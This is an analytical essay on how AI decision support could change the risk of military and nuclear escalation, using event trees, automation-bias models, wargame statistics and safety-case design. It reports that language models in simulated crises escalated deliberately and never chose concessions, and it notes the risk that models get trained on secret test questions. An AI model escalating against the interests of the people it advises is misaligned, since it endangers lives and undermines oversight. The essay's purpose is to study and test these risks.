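Studies of alarms and war games measure different things, and none of their results can be converted into the chance that people find a way out of a crisis. Barrett and colleagues estimate a risk per year, Schneider's 9 per cent is a share of plans, and the experts in the Taiwan game produced lists of orders.

To establish a good baseline, researchers would build several off-ramps into a game and record whether players noticed them in time and could choose them, and whether the other side recognised the attempt to de-escalate. This requires a live opponent, which neither Schneider's teams nor Lamparth's experts had. Researchers would also need to ask players afterwards why they ignored an option. Panda and Reddie regard this discussion as essential because a choice alone does not reveal the reasoning behind it.

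Researchers should also run the same crisis game with people alone, models alone, and people advised by a model. The third group matters most, since governments are buying AI to advise leaders rather than replace them. Rautenbach wants governments and funders to pay for more games that show how people and machines decide together under pressure.

Such games would have to be large. Suppose 9 per cent of unaided teams used nuclear weapons in a severe crisis and an AI adviser doubled the rate to 18 per cent. Researchers would need about 225 teams in each group, or 450 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level. Schneider and colleagues gathered 115 teams over about two years. Detecting a smaller increase, which would still be serious if the outcome were nuclear war, would take many more teams.

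The games are also a good guide only if the players resemble the people who would face a real crisis. Seventy-one per cent of Schneider's players were American, and Lamparth and colleagues say that their sample leans towards an American view. Nobody has published comparable games with Chinese or Russian officials. Volunteers in a three-hour game also have little in common with a president who has been awake for two days. If lack of sleep makes leaders much worse at managing crises, these games overstate how well people do, and an AI system could outperform leaders more easily.

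## How the five links combine to raise or lower risk

Even if AI handled one part of a crisis better than tired leaders do, the crisis as a whole might not become safer. A mistake leads to war only if no link in the chain stops it. Software that interprets radar better than a tired officer can still raise the risk of war if a navy that buys it also cuts the time for checking.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (US National Academies, 2023) describes event trees, which engineers use for problems like this. An analyst starts with one event, such as an alarm that may mean an incoming missile, and works forward through everything that could follow. Each branch gets a probability that depends on what came before it. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree works in the opposite direction.

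### Three invented cases

An event tree for the disputed strait starts with an incident, meaning an encounter that someone could mistake for an attack. The yearly risk is the number of incidents multiplied by five probabilities, one for each link. The numbers below are invented to show how the links combine and are not real estimates.

| | People alone | AI with faster doctrine | AI with unchanged doctrine |
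|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Crew or machine misreads the incident as an attack | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Supervisor accepts the error | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Commander authorises force before review | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rival retaliates | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nobody takes an off-ramp | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Yearly risk** | **0.005** | **0.026** | **0.0026** |

The risk is a clash that neither side stops, whether or not it becomes nuclear. Without AI, the crew misreads one incident a year and a supervisor accepts half of those errors. About once in ten years, an accepted error leads to the use of force before anyone has reviewed the report. In most of those cases the other side doesn't retaliate or the two sides find a way to de-escalate, so a clash that neither side stops happens about once in 200 years.

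In both AI cases the machine makes fewer errors than the crew did. Supervisors accept a larger share of its errors because they trust it, and the rival retaliates a little less often because some of A's hits now land on uncrewed drones. With unchanged doctrine, an unstoppable clash happens about once in 390 years. With faster doctrine it happens about once in 39 years, five times as often as with people alone.

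The machine would perform the same in a laboratory test in both AI cases, although one carries ten times the risk of the other. Under faster doctrine, the machine would have to misread about 0.4 per cent of incidents instead of 2 per cent to bring the risk back down to the level of people alone. Restoring just one of the other factors (the incident count, the review time or the off-ramps) to its old value would still leave the risk more than twice as high as with people alone.

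For scale, Hellman estimates that nuclear deterrence has roughly a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. He starts with two figures that are plainly wrong, 1 per cent a day and one in a million a year, and narrows the range from both ends by a factor of ten at a time. His estimate covers every route to nuclear war, so it cannot be used to check the invented figures.

### Whose numbers are these?

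The case with faster doctrine reflects the pessimists' view that even a machine that works well leads to more encounters, earlier shots and fewer chances for governments to stop. The case with unchanged doctrine reflects the optimists' view, which holds only under certain conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* similarly argues that better detection in nuclear command systems could strengthen deterrence if armed forces manage automation bias and other hazards well.

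People who put politics first would ask what happens if a government adopts the faster doctrine without buying any AI. The table gives the yearly risk for all four combinations of doctrine and AI.

| | Cautious orders | Faster orders |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| With AI | 0.0026 | 0.026 |

Faster orders, which here include the extra incidents and the missed chances to de-escalate, multiply the risk by ten with or without AI. AI roughly halves the risk under either set of orders. On these numbers, the risk is highest under an aggressive government without AI.

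The pessimists can accept all of this and still be right, because they think buying the machine changes the orders. Robert Work makes this kind of argument when he worries about a competitor who delegates more. If AI has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing an otherwise cautious government into faster orders, it raises the risk on average, because faster orders add much more risk than the better machine removes. The three views therefore disagree mainly about whether armed forces that buy faster machines can keep their old orders.

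### Safer encounters, and more of them

With unchanged doctrine, AI cuts the risk per incident from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 7,800, but the annual risk returns to its original level if the number of incidents rises from 20 to 39 a year. Developers report errors per incident, and a ministry that compares only those figures will miss the effect of more incidents.

Drones could bring more incidents because navies risk them more freely and rivals shoot at them more readily. Better sensors also pick up faint echoes that an older radar would have missed and that then have to be explained. Even the safety gain may lead to more incidents, because an admiral who hears that patrols are twice as safe may order more of them.

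Cutting the number of alarms may also help less than expected. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate in their model of American and Russian warning systems, the risk of war fell by a smaller proportion. This is mostly a result of their statistical method, which estimates how often officers dismiss serious alarms from the number they have already dismissed. Fewer past alarms therefore lower the estimated chance that officers will dismiss the next one.

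### A better machine and a less careful supervisor

Multiplying the links treats them as independent, but how carefully the supervisor checks depends on the machine. *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 paper on how much time AI saves, models this dependence and predicts that people check less as they come to believe that a machine is more accurate.

A simple version shows why. Suppose that after checking a report for *t* minutes, a supervisor has a chance of *e*^(−*t*) of missing an error. The machine is wrong with probability *q*, and she regards a missed error as being as bad as *K* minutes of lost work. She keeps the sum of her checking time and her expected losses as low as she can, so she minimises

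*t* + *K* × *q* × *e*^(−*t*).

The best choice satisfies *q* × *e*^(−*t*) = 1/*K*. The left-hand side is the share of incidents in which an error gets past her, so at the best choice that share is 1/*K* however accurate the machine is. The results below use *K* = 62.5, about an hour's work.

| Machine misreads | She checks for | Errors she accepts | Errors that get through per 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
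| 8% | 97 seconds | 20% | 16 |
| 4% | 55 seconds | 40% | 16 |
| 2% | 13 seconds | 80% | 16 |
| 1% | no time | 100% | 10 |

The share of incidents the machine misreads can fall from 8 to 2 per cent without reducing the number of errors that reach the commander, because the supervisor spends less time checking as the machine improves. Once the share falls below 1.6 per cent, she stops checking. Further improvements then reduce the risk, but she no longer catches any of the remaining errors.

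She also has to know how accurate the machine is. If it misreads 2 per cent of incidents and she believes the figure is 1 per cent, she will not check at all, and 20 errors per 1,000 incidents will get through. That is worse than with the older machine, which was wrong twice as often. With doctrine unchanged, the yearly risk would rise from 0.0026 to 0.0032.

An error that could start a war should count for far more than an hour's work. If she counted a missed error as equal to 100 hours' work, an error would get through in only one in 6,000 incidents. But she would then need nearly five minutes for each report from a machine that misreads 2 per cent of them, and she may not have that long if a drone is closing on a frigate.

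*Counting the Bandages* tested two of its predictions on AI reviewers rather than people, but did not test its claim that as many errors get through with better machines as before. That claim also depends on how quickly checking finds errors. Under other assumptions in the paper, slightly more errors get through as the machine improves.

Experiments with people support the general direction. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a study in NASA's archive, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft while software watched for faults. They were much worse at noticing the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. More generally, people tend to do better with more automation while it works and worse when it fails. The drop in performance seems largest when software goes from analysing information to choosing the action, as when it goes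 from giving a picture of the strait to recommending a shot.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. People who saw the model's output directly adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

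Designers can weaken this dependence. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that the kinds of AI help that were most useful when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing people the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, avoided the problem. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right and stayed about the same where it was wrong. A naval display built this way would show the frigate's radar signal and course but not the label "hostile". However, checking a fact online is much calmer work, and an officer with ten seconds to decide may need the label.

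### What the tree leaves out

Links also fail together when both sides make the same mistake. Suppose A and B bought software that learned from the same data, and one in five of A's misreadings comes with a matching error on B's side. B then always retaliates, and the chance that nobody takes an off-ramp rises to 0.5, because both governments' screens show an attack. In the other four-fifths of cases the chances stay at 0.4 and 0.1. The probability of retaliation with no off-ramp is now

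0.2 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.132,

instead of 0.04. The yearly risk with AI and unchanged doctrine rises from 0.0026 to 0.0084, which is worse than with people alone. An analyst who averaged each link separately and then multiplied the averages would get 0.094 instead of 0.132, because the averages hide the fact that the bad values arrive together.

Shared faults matter even more when the aim is to prove that a system is extremely safe. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose an event tree for AI in nuclear command systems. It starts with software reporting a threat that does not exist, then branches on whether back-up systems correct the data and whether operators check the original sensor readings. They suggest that states might agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. If the software produced one false alarm a year, seven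 independent safeguards that each failed one time in ten would meet that target. If a single fault disabled all seven once in every 10,000 false alarms, the risk would be a thousand times too high. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods are weak on human and organisational failures, which are a likely source of shared faults.

A crisis also raises the risk at several links at once, even without shared software, because incidents multiply, commanders hurry and governments trust each other less. In Barrett and colleagues' model, crises are rare and last only 13 to 30 days, but they account for about half of the average yearly risk. A single tree with one average value for each link would understate the danger, so analysts should draw separate trees for quiet years and for crises.

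The tree also treats the rival's behaviour as chance, although B watches what A's machines do and adjusts. If A's drones always hold fire near fishing boats, B can put its marines in fishing boats. Barrett and colleagues' model has the same gap, since it takes the chance of a crisis as given, whatever the two governments do. For opponents who adapt, the National Academies point to game theory and adversarial risk analysis. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals and beliefs and uses them to work out its likely moves. The method suits a contest between a few governments that know each other fairly well, and it would calculate the number of incidents that the tree assumes.

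The tree leaves out deliberate escalation because every path begins with a misreading. In Payne's simulated crises, the models made most of their escalatory moves deliberately. If leaders start wars deliberately with a probability of 0.01 a year, with or without AI, the total annual risk of war is 0.015 with people alone and about 0.0126 with AI and unchanged doctrine. AI then roughly halves the risk of a mistaken war but cuts the total risk by only about a sixth. The total could easily rise if AI also persuaded a leader that a surprise attack would now succeed. The tree also omits real attacks that the machine fails to report, so it does not account for the harm a cautious setting could do.

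### The link that matters most

The five links multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the risk. The link whose value could vary by the largest factor therefore contributes the most uncertainty. The table starts from a baseline of AI with unchanged doctrine and changes one link at a time. The ranges are judgements, some better supported than others.

| Link changed | Range tried | Yearly risk |
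|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 10 to 60 | 0.0013 to 0.0077 |
| Machine misreads | 0.005 to 0.05 | 0.0006 to 0.0064 |
| Supervisor accepts the error | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.0010 to 0.0029 |
| Commander authorises force before review | 0.04 to 1 | 0.0005 to 0.0128 |
| Rival retaliates | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0013 to 0.0051 |
| Nobody takes an off-ramp | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.0013 to 0.0128 |

The supervisor's link has the narrowest range, partly because experiments such as the one with West Point cadets give some idea of how often people let a machine's errors through. The doctrine link has the widest range, a factor of 25.

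That range is plausible. Barrett and colleagues assume that the chance of an alarm still being unresolved when time runs out is *e*^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the time allowed and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. They chose this formula on mathematical grounds and had little data to support it. If checking takes five minutes on average and the commander fires when time runs out, the chance is 0.2 with eight minutes allowed and 0.5 with three and a half. Software that halved the checking time while the commander kept all eight minutes would cut the chance to 0.04. The yearly risk would then be a tenth of that with people alone, which is the optimists' best case.

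At the other extreme, standing orders may let drones fire without human approval. The chance of force before review is then 1. The chance that the error gets past the supervisor is also 1, because no supervisor sees the report. With both links at 1, the yearly risk is 0.016, about three times the risk with people alone.

Studies of nuclear warning also suggest that time and orders matter. Barrett and colleagues found that the uncertain inputs that most widened the range of their results included the time available for a decision, the chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm, the number of serious alarms, and whether a missile seemed to come from land or from a submarine. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's published data on false alarms to study a lengthy crisis in which the superpowers were ready to launch on warning. It concluded that a false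 alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of such crises. This figure is not the chance of war, because a leader could still refuse to launch. Without a policy of launching on warning, the same alarms would be much less dangerous.

The off-ramp link is nearly as uncertain as the doctrine link, and nobody has measured it for people or for machines. But if AI leaves the off-ramp link unchanged, that uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with people alone. Whether people miss the off-ramp 10 or 40 per cent of the time, AI with unchanged doctrine still carries about half the risk of people alone. AI is less likely to leave the doctrine link unchanged, because many armed forces buy these systems to act sooner.

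## What a falsifiable safety case would have to show

A government that buys AI for its forces can promise to keep its existing orders and to give its leaders the time the software saves. Regulators would ask the builder of a nuclear reactor to back a promise of safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. No government seems to have published a safety case for the effect of AI on a crisis. Drafting one shows what evidence is missing and which results should change a government's mind.

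### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose A's navy claims that its drones will not fire on a frigate that is using only its navigation radar. Its evidence is a test in which the software sorted 10,000 recorded radar signals without a mistake. The navy also needs an argument that the test results apply in the strait, for example that the recordings include every radar that B's ships carry.

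A defeater is an observation or argument that would break a step of the safety case if it held. If B keeps some radar settings secret for wartime, the test result is still true but no longer supports the claim. A drone that fired on a frigate during an exercise would directly contradict the claim. The navy could address the secret settings by making its drones hold fire whenever a signal is unfamiliar, and then testing that they do. A safety case is falsifiable if its writers state in advance which results would make them withdraw it.

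*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, adopted them later. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

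Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" more than the method. Developers mostly test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engines are safe because of choices engineers made throughout the design, and a test such as a simulated bird strike is only one step. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published outline that supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument. In the radar example, that would mean presenting the 10,000 recordings without explaining why they resemble the strait.

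The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They share the worry about "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms what its writers already wanted to conclude. A ministry that has paid for a system and announced its delivery date is clearly at risk of this. It could reduce the danger by deciding before the tests begin which results would refute the safety case, and by paying an independent team to look for defeaters.

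### What British defence rules ask for

Britain already requires safety cases for much of its military equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known as Def Stan 00-056, sets the requirements for contractors. Ministry guidance quotes the standard's definition of a safety case, which must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The ministry must reduce risks to life until they are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. It must reduce intolerable risks whatever the cost.

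Def Stan 00-056 is poorly suited to assessing escalation risk because a contractor may be responsible only for the equipment. The ministry is responsible for concepts and doctrine, which may fall outside the contract. A contractor could therefore show that a drone works as specified without examining the orders that make it dangerous. The commanders who use the drone may write a separate operating safety case, which should cover rules of engagement.

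The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) adds rules for AI that, unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, cover decision-support software, including tools that draw up courses of action. Developers must test AI throughout the conditions it was designed for and show that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test its old behaviour as well as the new, because retraining can make a model forget what it learned. The ministry must also keep monitoring the system in service.

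Under JSP 936, developers of AI that replaces human decisions may also be able to argue that it is no riskier than the people it replaces. The directive's example is planning a vehicle's route, where a ministry could compare software with drivers on thousands of journeys. There are too few crises to make a similar comparison. If the doubts about how to assure a system are too great, the ministry must not adopt AI.

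The ministry describes many of these requirements as goals to work towards, because the tools for meeting them are still in development. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that AI may bring safety risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case.

Under the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, a Pentagon team is due to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want tests of decision-support systems to include situations in which time is short and escalation is likely.

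### The central claim

For crises, the most important claim in a safety case would be that, in specified crises, the AI-assisted force loses chances to de-escalate no more often than a matched human-only force, within a stated margin. Each part of this claim needs a definition before anyone can test it.

- **Stated crises** are a published list of scenarios, such as a shot at a frigate, a blockade and a false missile warning. A good result on these would not automatically cover a cyberattack on a nuclear command network.
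- **The last reversible step** is the last point at which the state can still stop without lasting harm. For a ballistic missile it comes just before launch, and for a drone attacking a crewed ship it comes just before the drone releases its weapon.
- **Losing the off-ramp** means that the leader reaches that point without having had a way out that she knew about and could choose, and that the rival could recognise.
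- **A matched force** has the same mission, budget and starting position, but no AI assistance. Each force should play under the orders it would really have. If the researchers gave both forces the same cautious orders, they would hide the change in doctrine that the previous section identified as a major source of risk.
- **The margin** is how much worse the AI-assisted force may be before the claim fails.

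A leader who sees a usable off-ramp and rejects it has not lost it in this sense. Researchers should still record her choice, because the software's advice may have influenced it.

The claim covers what happens in a crisis but not how often crises happen, so the safety case would also need patrol records showing that incidents had not become more common.

### One measure for each link

Researchers can test each link of the chain separately.

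| Link | Measure | Result that would refute the sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Technical behaviour | Share of recall orders that stop the force in time | Machines fail to stop more often than crewed units, by more than the margin |
| Operator performance | False reports of attack that get past the operator | More get through than with unaided crews |
| Command doctrine | Time between the first warning and the last reversible step | In the worst tenth of games, leaders have less time than without AI |
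| Adversary response | Share of stand-downs that the rival recognises | Rival players recognise fewer stand-downs by the AI-assisted force |
| Crisis dynamics | Reversible options that leaders receive, and that they take | Leaders receive or take fewer of them |

**Recall** is the easiest to test at sea. Testers would order drones to stop at unpredictable moments, with some radio links jammed. The standard has to be high because one drone that fails to stop can ruin a ceasefire. If each of 100 drones stops 99 per cent of the time when ordered and their failures are independent, the chance that all 100 stop is only 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, each drone could fail no more than about once in 1,950 recalls.

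Testers need some deception to measure how often operators miss a machine's mistakes, because those mistakes can be rare. A machine that is right 99.99 per cent of the time would have to produce about three million reports to give testers 300 mistakes to study. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, so they add images of weapons to some X-ray pictures. A navy could insert false tracks in the same way. But if it inserted many more than occur naturally, operators would become suspicious and do better than they would in service.

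A safety case needs to show more than the share of errors that an operator catches, because a better machine makes fewer errors to begin with. Even a machine that makes fewer errors could be more dangerous if most of them were false reports of attack.

**Time** to decide should be judged by the worst games, because averages can hide them. Suppose a force without AI leaves its leader 9, 10 and 11 minutes in three games, while an AI-assisted force leaves its leader 20, 20 and 1. The average rises from 10 minutes to nearly 14, but the leader with one minute is most likely to make a disastrous decision. If drones attack a crewed ship before anyone has told the leader about the crisis, her time is zero.

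**Recognition** should be tested with a separate team that plays the rival, B, and sees only what B could see, such as ship movements, radar tracks and public statements. A should really be standing down in some games and pretending in others. Otherwise, players could score perfectly by always assuming that A is standing down. A's public statements may not help them much, because SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) reports limited clarity about national positions and about terms such as "human control". If A announces that its drones are under human control, B may not know whether a person approves each shot.

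Independent judges should decide whether each reversible option would have stopped the escalation, without knowing whether staff or software proposed it. Otherwise, software could appear to improve a leader's list of options by adding empty gestures. Researchers should also count how often leaders take reversible options, since the models in Payne's games never chose a concession.

The central claim could still fail if all five sub-claims held, because small losses at several links add up. A force slightly worse on each measure might stay within every margin but lose the off-ramp much more often overall. Researchers would therefore need complete games to test the central claim, and separate tests of the links to find the cause of any failure.

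### How many games it would take

Suppose that people alone lose the off-ramp in 20 per cent of severe crisis games, and that the ministry accepts a margin of 5 percentage points. Researchers want no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a force that is worse by the full margin. If the two forces are in fact equally good, they also want an 80 per cent chance of showing that the AI-assisted force is within the margin. The number of games needed in each group is about

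*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 790.

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk of error, and 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of success. The term 0.2 × 0.8 measures how much the results of single games vary by luck.

If the human-only force lost the off-ramp in 158 of its 790 games, the AI-assisted force would pass by losing it in about 170 or fewer. If it lost the off-ramp in about 226 or more, researchers could conclude that it was worse by more than the margin. A result in between would be inconclusive, and the safety case would fail for lack of evidence.

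Unlike the usual test for a statistically significant difference, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Suppose a ministry ran only 50 games with each force, and the human-only force lost the off-ramp in 10 and the AI-assisted force in 13. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the results would still be compatible with the AI-assisted force losing off-ramps nearly 20 percentage points more often. They would therefore not show that AI had done no harm.

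The number of games depends heavily on the margin.

| Margin | Games in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 790 |
| 2 points | about 4,950 |
| 1 point | about 19,800 |

A 5-point margin would allow the AI-assisted force to lose a quarter more crises than people do, which is hard to defend if nuclear weapons are involved. A 1-point margin is easier to defend but probably impossible to test with human players. Schneider and colleagues gathered 115 teams in about two years. At that pace, 1,580 games with one team each would take about 27 years, and a live rival team in every game would double the number of teams needed.

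Reusing players adds less evidence than recruiting new ones, because a cautious team tends to be cautious in every game. If each team played four games and the results within a team had a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 1,500 games in each group. Language models could play that many overnight, but the results would be evidence about teams of language models, not teams of people.

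A system that is clearly better than people needs fewer than the 790 games to test. If the AI-assisted force really lost the off-ramp in only 15 per cent of games, about 180 games in each group would usually be enough to show that it was within the 5-point margin, and about 710 to show that it was better outright.

The comparison must always be with people working without AI. If a ministry compared each new system with the one before it, a force could go from losing 20 per cent of crises to 25, then 30, then 35, and pass every test. JSP 936 leaves some room for this because it lets AI assurance compare a new system with existing technology as well as with human decision-making.

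### Failures too rare to test

Some failures have to be much rarer than one in five. Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that the result leaves reasonably possible is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

A run of 300 trials without a failure shows that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Testers would need 30,000 such trials to show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000. If one of the 30,000 failed, the upper limit on the rate would rise to about 1 in 6,300, and testers would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

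Software engineers have long objected that testing alone cannot practically demonstrate extreme reliability. Civil aviation aims for a critical system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly without a failure for more than 340,000 years to demonstrate that.

A clean record also predicts little under the statistical rule that Barrett and colleagues applied to false alarms. By that rule, the chance that *n* clean trials will be followed by another *n* is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. A drone fleet that has patrolled for five years without an accident therefore has only about an even chance of doing so for another five.

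Combining safeguards does not remove the problem, because a shared fault can disable several at once. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, and a shared fault disables both once in 1,000. Testers could check each safeguard in about 300 trials, but would have only about a one in four chance of seeing the shared fault. Proving independence can take almost as much testing as proving the original claim.

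The central claim avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns an outcome that is common in severe games. Researchers can measure whether AI raises a loss rate of 20 per cent, even though they cannot measure the yearly chance of nuclear war. But the games have to be severe enough for people to fail often, and a system that does well in them might still cause trouble in the milder incidents that navies deal with every month.

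### Wargames as evidence

Even 790 games in each group would prove little if the games did not resemble crises. League and Dawson write that most wargames presented as analytic have not properly quantified statistical significance, accounted for bias or included enough control games. They also note that games encourage players to act, while real leaders often wait. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few military models other than physics-based ones have been adequately validated. Engineers can check a physics-based model of a missile by firing one, but no similar test exists for a model of how a government would respond to a nuclear threat.

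A game can be less realistic when it is used to compare two forces than when it is used to forecast their loss rates. Suppose the true loss rates are 10 per cent without AI and 12.5 per cent with it, and the game makes everyone so eager to act that both rates double. The researchers would report 20 and 25 per cent, which exaggerates the danger, but they would still know which force was worse.

If the game distorts only one group's behavior, the measured difference between the groups will be wrong, however many games the researchers run. Players who know that nobody will die may accept software's advice more readily than a president would, or they may be more willing to ignore it because a mistake won't hurt them.

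Researchers can check parts of a game against reality. Before a naval exercise, they could use the game to predict how many recall orders would fail and how many false tracks operators would accept, publish the prediction, and then compare it with what happened. They could also replay past crises, though players might recognise the Cuban missile crisis and repeat what Kennedy did. League and Dawson also suggest comparing models' play with mathematically optimal strategies, but they acknowledge that no single check will be enough, because there has been no nuclear war to compare a game with.

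A bad result in a wargame should therefore count for more than a good one. If an AI-assisted force loses many more chances to de-escalate than people without AI do, the ministry has a specific problem to explain or fix. If the force does well, the ministry has one less reason to worry, but it has not shown how leaders would behave in a real missile attack.

### Rivals that nobody can inspect

A's safety case depends on how B behaves, but A cannot test B's software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory military decisions. Even if A and B let each other inspect their systems, the inspectors would not know what to look for.

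Researchers can partly get around this by playing against several kinds of rival. One might wait for proof of an attack, another might retaliate at once, a third might run the same model as A, and a fourth might try to exploit A's rules. A's force would have to stay within the margin against each of them, because a good average could include a disastrous result against the rival that retaliates at once. With a margin of 5 points and 790 games in each of the two groups, four rivals would require 6,320 games. The claim would also cover only rivals resembling those four. If B adopted an untested policy, A would have a defeater and would need to test again.

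### Models that change after the test

A safety case for a ship's engine can stay valid for years, but one for an AI system can go out of date sooner because AI changes faster. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a model's accuracy drifts as data, adversaries or operations change, so a system that tested well can fail six months later. Developers also update models deliberately, and an update that improves a model's intelligence reports might also make its advice more forceful.

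Running 1,580 games after every update would be impractical. A shorter screening test could give the old and new versions the same few hundred crisis questions and compare how often each recommends force. If the difference exceeded a limit set beforehand, the safety case would lapse until researchers had rerun the games. Some of the questions would have to stay secret, or developers could train the model on them, deliberately or not.

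A ministry could avoid updates by keeping a local copy of one version. League and Dawson want this for research, but they note that locally stored models may not be the most advanced, which leaders are most likely to want. Political decisions can also force a ministry to change models. For example, a safety case based on Claude's behaviour would no longer apply once the armed forces followed the Pentagon's 2026 order to remove Anthropic's models.

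### Risk thresholds for nuclear command

Saltini and Pan propose that nuclear command systems keep the yearly chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million, a limit they base on the regulation of civil reactors. American regulators once mainly prescribed safety features, such as duplicate equipment, without estimating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to calculate those risks, and regulators made more use of such calculations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

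This approach specifies the required result and leaves the method open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the example of skydiving, where a regulator can require that a parachute open above 5,000 feet without specifying a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think this would suit nuclear-armed states, which will use AI in different ways and would object to having to use identical designs. They want these states to agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, then set numerical limits to put that goal into practice. The European Leadership Network (2025) also calls for thresholds for integrating AI into nuclear decision-making and wants the European Union to lead the international discussion.

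The analogy is weakest in the data available for estimating the risk. Reactor engineers can draw on long records of failures in pumps, valves and power supplies, but there are hardly any records of leaders receiving a convincing false alarm. Nobody could directly test a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, because that would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. If 10,000 computers each simulated one year per hour, they could cover that period in about four months, but the result would cover only the kinds of event the programmers had thought to include.

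Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little a promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees. That is a good reason to try, but a government might publish a reassuring figure based on assumptions that outsiders could not check.

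The proposal's goal that AI should not add to the risk is closer to something researchers can test than its numerical limit, because they can compare forces with and without AI. The limit matters because a system could do no worse than people and still be far too dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* takes a criterion from a 1957 American report on nuclear weapon accidents and applies it to full-scale nuclear war, which gives a limit of about 0.0005 per cent a year, or one war in 200,000 years. Its preliminary estimate of the actual risk is at least 100 times higher. If that is roughly right, the risk is already intolerable without AI, and an AI system that did no worse than people would leave it in place. Under British safety policy, the ministry would have to reduce such a risk whatever the cost.

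### Claims that armed forces could support now

Armed forces could make some narrower claims with a few hundred trials each, and without a realistic simulation of a nuclear crisis.

1. **A named drone obeys recall orders.** In stated waters, with stated levels of jamming, it stops attacking within 30 seconds. A run of 300 clean trials would support a failure rate below 1 per cent for one drone, though not for a fleet of 100.
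2. **A drone stops when its authority expires.** Engineers can build a clock and a boundary into the weapon, separate from the software that recognises targets, and test whether it stops when either limit is reached. A drone that carries on past the limit refutes the claim.
3. **Warning software cannot raise an alert by itself.** Inspectors can check the wiring and the procedures to see whether officers still receive the original sensor readings and can still call an independent station. The claim fails if the software is the only source left.
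4. **Trained operators catch errors on one task.** The experiment with West Point cadets shows how researchers could test aircraft identification. The claim would cover that task at that speed, and would need new tests if the task or the time allowed changed.
5. **One fixed version of a model does not favour force more than staff officers do.** Researchers could give both the same questions and set a margin for the difference. This would show what the model recommends, but not how leaders would use its advice.

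Each claim is useful because it can be proved wrong. If a drone ignores a recall order, its operators know what to repair and can keep it out of the strait until they have fixed it. A commander could also limit operations to what the tests covered, for example by sending ten drones instead of 100 or forbidding them to continue after losing radio contact.

The evidence supports a much weaker safety case for AI that advises leaders on whether to launch nuclear weapons. Its users cannot rehearse with realistic stakes, their rivals would hide their own systems, and the most important failures would be too rare to measure how often they occur. British policy bars the ministry from adopting AI when the problems of assuring it are too great, which fairly clearly rules out this use. A warning system with independent sensors would have a better chance of meeting the requirement, provided that the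 extra minutes it gave were used to check the alarm.
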